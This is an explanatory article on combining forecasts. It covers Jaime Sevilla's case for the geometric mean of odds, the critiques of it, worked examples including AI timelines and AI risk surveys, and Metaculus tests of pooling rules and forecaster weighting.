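# Jaime Sevilla's advice on combining forecasts: the geometric mean of odds

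## What Sevilla recommends and how the calculation works

Forecast aggregation means combining several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. The formula used is called a pooling rule, and the most familiar one averages the probabilities. In three 2021 posts on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, Jaime Sevilla argued for a different default, the geometric mean of odds. This rule converts each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the n-th root for n forecasters, and converts the result back into a probability.

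Sevilla was then a doctoral researcher at the University of Aberdeen, working on how to explain the inferences of Bayesian networks, according to his *cv*. He paused the doctorate in 2022 and co-founded Epoch AI, a research institute that studies where AI is heading. Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* page lists him as its chief executive. His interest in pooling was practical. In *Aggregating forecasts*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, he described forecasting workshops in which colleagues arrived at different estimates and had no time to discuss the differences. He thought it would be better for them to compare their reasoning and move towards a shared view, but that is slow, and a pooling rule is a quicker substitute.

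Much of the data in the debate comes from Metaculus, a website where anyone can sign up and give a probability for a question such as whether the US and China will go to war before 2035. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, forecasters earn scores that reward them for stating what they believe, and the site is not a prediction market. Metaculus also publishes a "community prediction", the median of its users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones.

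Sevilla made the general case for pooling odds on 3 September 2021. On 6 October, in response to requests for more nuance, he published a flowchart of exceptions. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, published on 29 December, he tentatively made extremizing, which moves the pooled forecast away from 50%, part of his default method. He also edited the October post to withdraw one recommendation and to link to an argument against extremizing and to the December post, so a reader who stops at its opening line will miss his change of mind. The edits are undated, but he almost certainly added the last link after the December post appeared.

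### From probabilities to odds and back

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

o = p / (1 − p), and in the other direction p = o / (1 + o)

A probability of 20% is odds of 1:4, or 0.25. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(o). They are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%, and they have no upper or lower limit. They are about 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, so the step from 99% to 99.9% is about as long as the step from 90% to 99%. On the probability scale, it is a tenth as long.

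For n forecasts of the same event, the rules that matter most here are these:

| Pooling rule | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n |
| Median | The middle forecast in order of size, or the mean of the middle two |
| Geometric mean of odds | O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then p = O / (1 + O) |

Averaging the log odds and converting the result back to odds gives the same answer as taking the geometric mean of the odds, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Writers use both names for the method.

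In September, Sevilla used the chance of a nuclear war in a given year as his worked example. He took four estimates from different sources, which an earlier forum article had combined using the arithmetic mean.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40% | 1:70 | −4.25 |
| 2.21% | 1:44 | −3.79 |
| 0.39% | 1:255 | −5.54 |
| 0.40% | 1:249 | −5.52 |

The probabilities add up to 4.40%, so their mean is 1.10%. For the other rule, the four log odds average about −4.78. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of about 0.0084, or 1:119, and that is a probability of about 0.84%. (The median, for comparison, is 0.90%.)

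The gap is less than 3 in 1,000, but Sevilla pointed out that it is still a factor of 1.3 in the odds. He thought this would matter mainly to someone who uses the pooled figure as a starting point for further Bayesian updating, since the final odds scale with the initial ones. He expected the difference to be minor in a cost-benefit calculation, but he seems to underestimate it for rare events. If the probability of a catastrophe drops from 1.10% to 0.84%, the expected loss also drops by about a quarter.

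The two rules differ much more when one forecast is extreme. Suppose an outsider gives an event a probability of 10%, and an insider with privileged information gives it 1 in 1,000. The odds are 1:9 and 1:999, their geometric mean is about 1:95, and the pooled probability is 1.04%. If the insider instead says 1 in 10,000, the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1:300, or a probability of 0.33%. The mean of probabilities hardly changes, from 5.05% to 5.005%.

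Sevilla saw this as a reason not to average probabilities. One commenter objected that the example was slightly unfair because it tells the reader that the more extreme forecaster is better informed, which neither rule takes into account. Sevilla agreed that he had framed it that way for illustration, but said the point holds even if both forecasters are equally good. A very low forecast can pull the geometric mean of odds arbitrarily close to zero, but when there are only two forecasts, it can't pull the mean of probabilities below half of the other forecast.

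To see how often the choice matters, Sevilla simulated 100,000 sets of ten probabilities, with normally distributed log odds, and pooled each set both ways. When the individual forecasts mostly lay between 10% and 90%, the two answers typically differed by 0 to 3 percentage points. When they ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%, the difference was typically 0 to 18 points. Both ranges are roughly symmetric around 50%, so the simulation has little bearing on sets in which every forecast is small. In such sets, a gap of a few points can be a large multiple. The two answers in the insider example, 5.05% and 1.04%, are only four points apart but differ by nearly a factor of five.

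### How to tell which rule is better

Comparing pooling rules on real questions requires a score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast p and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over N questions. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, again averaged:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − x)²

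Log score = −(1/N) × Σ [x ln(p) + (1 − x) ln(1 − p)]

Lower is better for both scores. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69, whatever happens. The scores differ in how they treat confident mistakes. A forecast of 90% for something that then fails to happen gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of 2.30. At 99.9%, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, close to its maximum of 1, while the log score triples to 6.91 and has no maximum. When forecasters lean the same way, the geometric mean of odds gives more extreme answers than the mean of probabilities. Using it therefore improves the log score more than the Brier score if they lean the right way, and worsens it more if they don't.

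### The October flowchart

The flowchart leads to the geometric mean of odds when each forecaster has weighed everything they know and the forecasts have no particular defect. Sevilla recommended this method because it did well in two large comparisons, handles extreme forecasts sensibly, and has a theoretical property that makes the pooled group update like one Bayesian reasoner. The exceptions depend on where the numbers come from or whether they have a known flaw.

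Some sets of forecasts are not rival opinions at all but answers under different assumptions, only one of which can hold. Sevilla's example is a researcher who estimates when transformative AI (AI with very large effects on society) will arrive, first assuming that it grows out of transformers, the neural network design behind current language models, and then assuming that it comes from emulated minds. Here he recommends the mean of probabilities, with each answer weighted by the probability of its assumption:

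P(event) = P(A₁) × P(event given A₁) + P(A₂) × P(event given A₂) + …

Suppose the researcher gives the transformer route a probability of 80% and the emulation route 20%, and puts the chance of arrival by some date at 50% under the transformer route and 5% under the emulation route. The formula gives 41%. A geometric mean of the odds with the same weights would give about 36%, which contradicts the researcher's starting probabilities. The unweighted average is correct only if the assumptions are equally likely.

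The default handles outliers poorly. If four forecasters say 10% and a fifth says one in a million, the geometric mean of odds is about 1.1%, and if the fifth says exactly zero, the pooled probability is zero whatever the others say. If such a forecast comes from someone poorly calibrated, whose stated probabilities do not match how often such events happen, Sevilla would leave it out and take the geometric mean of the rest. If it cannot be left out, he suggests a rule that resists outliers, such as the median, which is 10% here.

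*Samotsvety Nuclear Risk Forecasts — March 2022* used a similar method. The forecasters disagreed sharply on questions including the odds of a tactical nuclear strike on London once a nuclear exchange in NATO had begun, so they dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Sevilla would exclude an extreme forecast because its author is badly calibrated, whereas trimming both ends excludes it because it is extreme, even if it comes from a well-informed insider.

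The next exception is a known bias towards "yes". Metaculus users used to expect more questions to resolve positively than actually did. Simon M, the commenter who ran the first comparison of pooling rules on Metaculus data, thought this was because the site asks whether much-discussed events will happen, when the base rate for such events is perhaps low. To correct for the bias, he tried the geometric mean of the probabilities, without converting them to odds. It scored slightly better than the geometric mean of odds, and Sevilla put it in the flowchart as a correction that had worked on that dataset.

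The geometric mean of probabilities worked because it is inconsistent: its results for an event happening and not happening don't add up to 100%. For forecasts of 1% and 30%, it gives 5.5% for the event happening. For the event not happening, the forecasts are 99% and 70%, and it gives 83.2%. The two results add up to only about 89%. Dividing each by their sum fixes this and gives 6.2% for the event, which is exactly the geometric mean of odds. Without that correction, the rule gives a lower probability than the default, the geometric mean of odds, which helps if forecasters say "yes" too readily and hurts otherwise.

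Sevilla had earlier leaned towards the geometric mean of probabilities in *Aggregating forecasts*, mostly on intuition, until a commenter worked through a weather forecast. If Alice gives rain an 80% chance and Bob gives it 99%, the geometric mean of probabilities is 89% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which don't add up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives 95.2% and 4.8%.

By October he was calling the rule a "hack", and he showed how much its results depended on the wording of questions. For the last 860 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, he replaced every forecast with its complement, pooled the complements, and took the complement of the result, as if each question had asked whether the event would not happen. This makes no difference to the median, the mean of probabilities or the geometric mean of odds, but the geometric mean of probabilities did clearly worse. Later he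 reran the original comparison, found that the rule no longer beat the geometric mean of odds, and withdrew his endorsement in an edit. He had guessed that better corrections for the bias existed but did not supply one, so the advice in this part of the flowchart no longer comes with a formula.

Extremizing is for groups whose pooled forecasts have been underconfident (too close to 50%). It multiplies the average log odds by a factor d greater than 1, which is the same as raising the pooled odds to the power d. With d = 1.5, a pooled forecast of 80% (odds of 4) becomes 89% (odds of 8). In October Sevilla advised choosing d by checking which values would have worked on the same community's past questions, and in December he replaced that with a more principled method.

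The calculation so far treats all forecasters equally. One can instead give each forecaster a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and multiply each forecaster's log odds by their weight before adding. Sevilla thought the choice of weights mattered much more than the choice of pooling rule, but he wrote, "I do not have yet great recommendations on how to do weighting". Recency weighting, which favours newer forecasts, and track-record weighting, which favours people who have scored well before, seemed to him to work "at least in some cases". Metaculus at the time weighted newer forecasts heavily. It numbered the current forecasts from oldest to newest and gave the n-th a weight proportional to e^√n, so among 100 forecasts the newest counted about 19 times as much as the fiftieth.

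Whichever rule people use, Sevilla encouraged them to publish the number of forecasts and their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles next to the pooled figure. Ten people who all say 50% and ten who split evenly between 5% and 95% produce the same answer under every rule in the table above, and a reader would want to know which group produced it. He also warned against trying each exception and keeping the result one likes best. The flowchart's many branches make this tempting, and its only safeguard is the warning.

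Sevilla expected to know more within a year. He had no good way of detecting outliers, and he suspected that machine learning might find better pooling functions than anyone had tried. None of the existing rules handles a change of time span consistently. Suppose two forecasters put the yearly risk of an event at 10% and 0.1%, and the risk stays constant. The pooled ten-year risk depends on whether one pools the yearly forecasts first or converts each to a ten-year risk first. The mean of probabilities gives 40% if one pools first and 33% if one converts first, while the geometric mean of odds gives 10% and 12%.

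## When to average log odds and when to average probabilities, with AI forecasts as test cases

Sevilla's theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds relies on a property called external Bayesianity. A pooling rule has this property if pooling the forecasts and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating each forecast and then pooling, provided the forecasters agree on how strong the evidence is. The likelihood ratio measures that strength. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Under Bayes' rule, each forecaster updates by multiplying their odds by this ratio.

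Suppose two forecasters have odds of 1:1 and 1:4 (50% and 20%), and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 arrives.

| Pooling rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5, times 3 is 1.5, or 60% | √(3 × 0.75) = 1.5, or 60% |
| Mean of probabilities | 35%, which becomes 61.8% | 75% and 42.9%, which average 58.9% |

If new evidence multiplies each forecaster's odds by 3, it also multiplies the geometric mean of those odds by 3, so updating before or after combining the forecasts gives the same result. Sevilla cites a 1984 proof by Christian Genest that no other rule has this property, apart from versions that weight the forecasters unequally.

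There is also an argument that groups ought to update this way. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) extends to groups the "Dutch book" argument that anyone who departs from Bayes' rule will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Sevilla puts less weight on external Bayesianity than on accuracy, because the mean of probabilities also has attractive properties and it is unclear which properties matter most.

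Alex Mennen, the most persistent critic of Sevilla's default, thinks the property is undesirable because new evidence should change how far one trusts each expert. Some experts will have expected the evidence more than others, and a rule that keeps their weights the same ignores that difference.

The example above illustrates Mennen's point. Suppose the evidence had a 60% chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 20% chance otherwise. The first forecaster should then have expected the evidence with probability 40%, and the second with probability 28%. Adjusting their weights in proportion to these probabilities moves them from 50:50 to about 59:41. The weighted mean of 75% and 42.9% is then 61.8%, the same as pooling before updating. So the mean of probabilities is consistent after all if the weights change with the evidence, whereas the geometric mean of odds needs fixed weights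 to be consistent.

Sevilla agreed that evidence about the experts should change their weights, but he didn't see how pooling forecasts provides any such evidence. Mennen answered that evidence about the event is also evidence about the experts. This seems right if only one expert has the correct model. If the experts have overlapping information, a single surprise is much weaker evidence about whom to trust, and fixed weights do less harm.

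### The link to scoring rules

Eric Neyman, who had co-written a paper on the subject, pointed out that each pooling rule naturally corresponds to a scoring rule. For example, someone might have to submit a single forecast knowing only that one expert says 10% and another says 50%. A crude strategy is to copy one expert at random. Under the Brier score, this has an expected loss of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't.

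The mean of the two probabilities, 30%, has a loss of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, an improvement of 0.04 in both cases. No other forecast guarantees an improvement that large. For example, a forecast of 35% has a lower loss if the event happens, but its improvement is less than 0.01 if it doesn't.

Under the log score, the same reasoning leads to the geometric mean of odds. If two experts give odds of 1:9 and 1:1, copying one at random brings an average penalty of 1.498 if the event happens and 0.399 if it doesn't. The geometric mean of their odds is 1:3, or 25%, which brings penalties of 1.386 and 0.288. The penalty is about 0.11 lower either way, which is again the largest improvement anyone can guarantee.

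Neyman advised using the same judgement to choose both the score and the pooling rule, rather than matching the pooling rule to whichever score one faces. Someone who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.01% has the same reason to use the log score as to pool odds. Pooling the odds of each forecast with those of a 50% forecast gives about 9% and 1% respectively. For someone who considers both 1% and 0.01% practically zero, averaging probabilities loses nothing of interest.

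### The case for averaging probabilities

Mennen's main objection, in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, is that the geometric mean of odds can give incoherent answers, with probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events, A, B and C, will happen, and three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. For event A, the odds are 1:1, 1:3 and 1:3, so the pooled probability is 32.5%. By symmetry, B and C also get 32.5%, and the total is 97.4% before rounding. Averaging the probabilities gives each event a third, which adds up to 100%.

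Sevilla replied in *A Bayesian aggregation paradox* that the problem comes from merging outcomes before pooling. The experts' relative odds for A, B and C are 2:1:1, 1:2:1 and 1:1:2. Multiplying these column by column gives 2:2:2, so each event gets a probability of one third. The discrepancy appears only if one first merges B and C into "not A". He connected this to a more general problem with Bayesian updating, which a commenter illustrated with a coin that may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. Seeing heads is evidence against "fair" if the likely alternative is a two-headed coin, but evidence for it if the likely alternative is a two-tailed one. The strength of evidence against a merged category therefore depends on what one already believed about its parts.

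The diagnosis is correct, but it doesn't fix the rule. Mennen had already objected to a similar repair, arguing that the probability of A should not rise just because somebody also asked about B and C. In the original example it rises by less than a percentage point, but it can rise much further. Suppose two experts both give A 10%, and one gives B 89% and C 1% while the other gives B 1% and C 89%. If they are asked only about A, every averaging rule returns 10%. Pooling all three outcomes in Sevilla's way gives A about 35%. Most forecasting questions ask for a yes or no, so "no" covers many different futures, and nobody can say which way of dividing them is right.

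Mennen argues that the mean of probabilities is correct, by the ordinary rules of probability, if one of several models or experts is right, the others add nothing, and we can't tell which one is right. Sevilla accepts this. Mennen also admits that averaging can fail. If two experts with independent evidence each moved to 25%, the combined answer should be 10% if they started at 50%, but 50% if they started at 10%.

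Mennen was less willing to concede that averaging log odds could ever be right, until a commenter built a model to show when it could be. In this model, the experts all watch the same stream of news, but each stops at a different random time, and nobody knows who stopped last. More extreme forecasts tend to come from experts who saw more news, so those forecasts should get more weight. In the commenter's simulations, averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. Mennen first disputed the set-up but then accepted it.

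Extreme forecasts don't always reflect more knowledge, though. Mennen describes one expert who thinks a coin is fair, and so gives any particular sequence of 20 flips a chance of about one in a million, and another who gives one specific sequence a 10% chance. The second expert claims special information, but the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 0.03%, some 300 times lower than that expert's forecast.

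The philosopher Toby Ord objected that the geometric mean of odds can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the choice is between a certain payoff of 10 and a gamble that pays 500, and two experts put the probability of winning at 10% and 0.1%. The mean of the probabilities is 5.05%, so the gamble is worth about 25 and is better than the certain payoff. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, so the gamble is worth about 5 and is worse. If the second expert instead says 0.0000001%, the mean of the probabilities barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls so far that the gamble would be a bad choice even with a prize 1,000 times larger. Ord thought this was crazy, given that one of the two experts still says 10%.

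The example did not entirely persuade Sevilla. He suspected that it works because readers implicitly assume that one of the experts is simply right, a case where he already recommends averaging probabilities. He suggested averaging probabilities for "hedgehogs", who reason from one big idea, and using the geometric mean of odds for "foxes", who weigh many ideas. He admitted that he based this distinction more on intuition than on argument.

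The forecaster Nuño Sempere questioned whether competent people disagree like this. He was responding to a variant in which two surveyors put the chance of a rented flat collapsing tonight at 50% and 0.00000000001%. He thought that either one of them knew something decisive or something had gone badly wrong. If the second surveyor would bet heavily at those odds, Sempere would take the tiny number very seriously. Ord replied that scientists often report such numbers because they run a calculation and forget to allow for the chance that it is wrong.

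That last point deserves more weight than the thread gave it, because it means the dispute is about the experts, not about decisions. A gambler needs the actual probability, whichever rule supplies it. The average of the probabilities is closer to it if very low forecasts usually come from overconfident calculations, while the geometric mean of odds is closer if they usually come from calibrated people with good information.

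### When each rule is exact

*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* makes an exception for models with exclusive assumptions, which depends on telling such models apart from what Sevilla calls "all-considered views". A commenter objected that the distinction is blurry, since a person's judgement is also a kind of model. Sevilla then speculated that what matters is how much the forecasters' information differs.

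Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each rule for combining two forecasts is exactly right, and checked the results by simulation. The mean of probabilities is exact when only one of two possible cases is true and each forecast gives the probability for a different case. Their example is a question about "Cambridge", where the probability of yes is 30% if the asker means the English city and 80% if they mean the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the probability of yes is 55%.

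When two calibrated forecasters start from 50% and see independent evidence, the correct way to combine their forecasts is to multiply the odds. Two forecasts of 80% then combine to 94%, whereas averaging either the probabilities or the log odds gives 80%. If both forecasters are overconfident and state log odds twice as large as their evidence supports, the geometric mean of odds is exact. It is also exact when calibrated forecasters have the same evidence, but so is every other average, because their forecasts are identical.

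Tammet and colleagues also measured how much the wrong rule worsens forecasts. The figures below are the extra log score per forecast, in bits, compared with the exact rule.

| How the two forecasts arise | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two cases applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, starting from 50% | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
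| Independent evidence, both forecasters double their log odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

After ten bets at even odds, someone losing 0.089 bits per bet would have about half as much money as a rival using the exact rule. The two averages are close throughout the table, and the geometric mean of odds does slightly better overall. But the forecasts based on independent evidence all lay between 5% and 95% before any doubling, so the results provide little evidence about the extreme disagreements that worried Ord.

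They also offer only weak support for Sevilla's default. With ten forecasters and independent evidence, the geometric mean of odds would be exact only if each forecaster exaggerated their log odds tenfold. Real groups share much of their evidence, so the rule is at best an approximation. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues on philosophical grounds that whether any form of averaging is right depends on the evidence behind the forecasts.

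### Yearly risks and longer periods

A constant yearly risk p gives a total risk of 1 − (1 − p)^T over T years. Because this formula is nonlinear in p, averaging before applying it gives a different answer from averaging afterwards. This is true for both probabilities and log odds. For yearly risks of 10% and 0.1%, the mean of probabilities therefore gave a ten-year risk of 40% when averaging the yearly risks and 33% when averaging the ten-year risks.

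Mennen had a good explanation for the mean of probabilities. Someone who doesn't know the yearly risk should lower their estimate after each year without the event, because each such year is evidence that the lower figure is right. In this example, the pooled yearly risk starts at 5.05% but should fall to about 2.7% after ten years without the event. Wrongly holding it at 5.05% gives a ten-year risk of 40%. If one of the two forecasters is right, the correct ten-year risk is 33%.

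The geometric mean of odds can't be defended in this way. Each forecast implies a full set of probabilities for the event happening in year one, year two and so on. Pooling those sets geometrically, as Sevilla's reply to Mennen would suggest, gives a constant risk of about 5.2% a year. Pooling only the forecasts for the coming year gives 1.04%. The results differ for the same reason as with events A, B and C, because "not this year" combines all the later years into one outcome. Sevilla noticed a version of this problem while answering Ord, and thought it a strong argument against the geometric mean.

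Ord's example was an institution with those two yearly chances of failing. Its expected lifespan is about 20 years if one averages the probabilities and about 100 if one takes the geometric mean of the odds. Averaging the lifespans implied by each expert's estimate, 10 years and 1,000, gives 505. Ord concluded that it is better to carry the whole spread of estimates through the calculation than to combine them at the start. Sevilla disagreed. He held that there is one best probability regardless of its use, and that the spread matters mainly for judging how much new information might change it.

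### AI timelines and AI risk

Timelines for transformative AI provide the clearest case for averaging probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sevilla's transformer and emulated-minds models give chances of 60% and 5% by some date, and that their assumptions are equally likely. The mean of the probabilities is 32.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 21.9%. The 21.9% cannot be right, because the transformer model alone contributes half of 60%, or 30%, to the overall probability.

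Estimates of AI risk are harder to classify. Suppose three people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 20.3%, and the geometric mean of odds is 9.4%. Sevilla's rule favours the lower figure if all three have weighed each other's arguments. It favours the higher figure if they disagree because each is committed to a different view of how AI will develop, and one of those views is right. Readers cannot tell from the numbers alone which description fits, and people who publish such estimates rarely say enough about how they reached them.

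The choice of average made about a sixfold difference to a 2022 estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, posted on the EA Forum under the name Froolow, Bates asked 42 people for the probability of each step in a six-step argument adapted from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith. A program then built 5,000 artificial forecasters by picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. Bates estimated the risk at about 1.6%, the geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 results. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities was 9.65%.

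The essay described the 5,000 results as worlds humanity might be living in. Several commenters pointed out that, on that reading, the mean is the only coherent choice. One noted that the essay gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk exceeds 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than the headline figure for all worlds together.

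Sevilla's main objection was to the essay's mixing of answers from different people, which treats the steps as independent, rather than to its pooling rule. He said he would have pooled each person's total risk by the geometric mean of odds. Bates had done something close to this in the comments, multiplying each respondent's own answers before pooling, and got about 2.3%. Correcting the mixing therefore changed the result far less than averaging probabilities would have. Sevilla also pointed out that averaging probabilities has the opposite weakness, because one alarmed person among ten can keep the pooled risk above a tenth of their own estimate, however confident the other nine are.

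Outliers also affected the result. Bates had to change answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, because the odds are zero at 0% and undefined at 100%. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers at each step, as a commenter suggested, raised the geometric mean of odds to around 7%. Bates thought the argument over averages distracted from the essay's main claim, that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3% but could be very high.

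The choice of respondents may matter more than either. Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk received 44 answers, the lowest of which was 1.9%. The group's central estimate was between 20% and 40%, depending on which of two questions is used and whether one takes the median, the mean of probabilities or the geometric mean of odds. Both surveys record what particular groups believed several years ago.

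## How the pooling rules and weights have scored

When Sevilla first recommended the geometric mean of odds, he could cite only one direct test in its favour on real forecasts. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used forecasts from over 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. Their method, an extremized version of the geometric mean of odds, did best. By Sevilla's account, the plain version also beat the mean of probabilities and the median, but did worse than some of the more complex methods. Despite the many forecasters, the test had only 69 outcomes, one per event, which is not many for telling apart rules whose answers usually differ by a few percentage points.

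Sevilla also mentioned simulations in which pooling odds did better, such as those in a 2012 geoscience paper by Allard and colleagues. Simulations are weak evidence here, since each rule scores best when the simulation's assumptions suit it.

An older experiment, reported in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (Seaver, 1978), produced a tie between the mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds. Ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students, answered 100 general knowledge questions with two possible answers each. They chose the answer they thought more likely and stated their probability that it was correct. For most of the questions they then exchanged views in some form and answered again. When Seaver's scores are converted to Brier scores, where lower is better, the geometric mean of odds did better before the exchange (about 0.215 against 0.219) and the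 mean of probabilities did better after it (0.212 against 0.222).

Individuals answering alone averaged 0.253, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Combining four people's answers by either method therefore helped much more than choosing the better of the two methods. Seaver also tried weighting people by how much they trusted themselves and each other, which made little difference. Treating the four answers as independent evidence gave scores no better than the individuals' own, presumably because the students knew and misremembered many of the same things.

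Sevilla said the rules tied because the individual forecasts lay between 5% and 95%, a range too moderate for them to differ much.

### Simon M's test on Metaculus

Simon M reported a much larger test in the comments under Sevilla's September post. It pooled the forecasts on each of 847 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions in several ways, with and without the site's recency weights. The typical question had 78 forecasters, and about a tenth of the questions had fewer than 34.

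| Pooling rule | Weights | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | Recency | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | Recency | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Mean of probabilities | Recency | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Geometric mean of odds | None | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | None | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Mean of probabilities | None | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the other two rules on both scores, with or without recency weights. But adding the weights lowered the Brier score by 0.013 to 0.016, more than the 0.006 to 0.008 gained by switching from the mean of probabilities to the geometric mean of odds. With the weights, even the mean of probabilities scored 0.122, better than the 0.130 of the unweighted geometric mean of odds. The pattern is much the same for the log scores.

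Recency weighting is less clearly useful for pooling forecasts outside Metaculus. A forecast on the site stays in the pool until its author updates it, so the pool for a question that has been open for a year may still contain forecasts from the first week. Recency weights mostly give those less influence than forecasts from people who have seen later news. Four colleagues who write down their estimates on the same afternoon have no stale forecasts to discount, so the choice of pooling rule may be their only way to improve the combined forecast.

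Simon M also scored the Metaculus prediction, the site's own formula, which gives more weight to users with good track records and also extremizes. It came first, with a Brier score of 0.110 and a log score of 0.359, and Simon M concluded that weighting by the quality of the forecaster beats weighting by recency. The evidence for this is weaker than for the rest of the table, partly because the Metaculus prediction was available for only 722 of the 847 questions, and the missing 125 may have been harder or easier than average. The formula also makes several adjustments at once, so we can't credit its lead to the track records alone. Simon M added that the Metaculus prediction had been underperforming more recently.

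The other limit is that the script sorted forecasts into whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so the results don't show how the rules handle a forecast of 1 in 1,000. This range also protected the geometric mean of odds from extreme outliers. If 78 people all say 50% and one of them switches to 1%, the pooled forecast falls only to about 48.5%. The table is good evidence for using the rule on a large crowd with moderate opinions, but it provides very little evidence about how the rule would work for a handful of experts estimating the probability of an unlikely catastrophe.

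A later comparison, in the comments on Sevilla's October post, was limited to 330 more recent questions. With recency weights, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.090, compared with 0.091 for the median and 0.094 for the mean of probabilities. Its lead over the median had almost disappeared, and its lead over the mean of probabilities had shrunk from 0.006 to 0.004. On the log score, its lead over the mean of probabilities was still about 0.02. The comparison also included the mean and median of a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, fitted to each set of forecasts. Neither improved on the geometric mean of odds. None of these tables has margins of error, so a difference of 0.001 is best read as no difference.

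The Metaculus ranking does not hold for every set of human forecasts. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that the mean of probabilities beat the geometric mean of probabilities and every "power mean" of the odds, a family of averages that includes the geometric mean as a limiting case.

### Choosing forecasters by track record

Sevilla thought that weighting forecasters by their track records sometimes worked. A more extreme version is to use only the best forecasters' predictions. Nikos Bosse, a Metaculus employee, tested this on the site's yes-or-no questions, 1,033 of which had at least 50 forecasters.

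For each question, Bosse ranked users by their reputation before it opened. Reputation is the average number of points a user has earned relative to others on past questions, and newcomers start slightly below zero. Bosse then took the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 users and pooled their forecasts with the same recency-weighted median as the community prediction. This amounts to giving those users a weight of one and everyone else a weight of zero.

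An elite of the top five forecasters had a worse average Brier score than everyone else on the question combined. The top ten did better than the rest on questions with few forecasters and worse on questions with many. Groups of 20 or more reliably beat the rest, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. Above that number, the rest did better than elite groups of every size. No elite group clearly beat the whole crowd, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters the elite did worse than the crowd on average.

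Reputation still has some use. Groups picked at random did considerably worse than elite groups of the same size, and the crowd got worse without its best members. It also got slightly worse without the members with the lowest reputation. Bosse suspected that these were newcomers more than bad forecasters, or that even weak forecasters contribute something the others lack.

A crowd can beat its best members because errors in opposite directions cancel. Bosse gives the example of an event whose true probability is 60%. If equal numbers of people say 30% and 90%, their average is exactly 60%, although each person is off by 30 percentage points. Adding excellent forecasters who say 58% or 62% cannot improve that average. Five people, however good, have fewer chances to cancel each other's errors than 200 people.

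The test was also somewhat unfair to small groups, because Bosse scored forecasts over the whole life of a question. Among 200 people someone is always updating, whereas five people may leave their forecasts untouched for months. One commenter thought this could explain the entire result, and Bosse agreed it probably explained a sizeable part. The result for five good users on a website may therefore not apply to five experts whom an organisation pays to revisit a question every week. Another commenter cited a 2014 study by Mannes and colleagues of 90 data sets, in which small groups of good judges did slightly better than whole crowds.

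The Metaculus prediction beat both the elite and the whole crowd in most of Bosse's comparisons, though its advantage may be smaller on questions with many forecasters. Bosse attributes the advantage to giving better forecasters more weight while still using what the others know. The Metaculus prediction also extremizes and uses a more sophisticated formula than the median, and Bosse did not measure how much each part contributes. Like Simon M's table, this study is better evidence for the complete formula than for track-record weights alone.

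### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The right weights can in principle never do worse than equal ones, but people have to estimate them from past results, and equal weights often score better than estimated ones. Forecasting researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle.

A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors that average out to zero, and the second forecaster's typical error is 10% larger than the first's. The best combination gives the first forecaster a weight of about 55%. Using any other weight w adds a penalty proportional to the square of the distance from the best one:

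extra error = k × (w − 0.55)²

Equal weights are always wrong by about 5 percentage points. An estimated weight may be right on average, but it will be too high in some samples and too low in others, and these misses don't cancel because they are squared. An estimated weight therefore beats equal weights only if its typical miss is less than 5 points. With normally distributed errors, that takes a record of about 110 past questions for each forecaster. With a shorter record, equal weights would do better, even though the forecasters do differ in skill.

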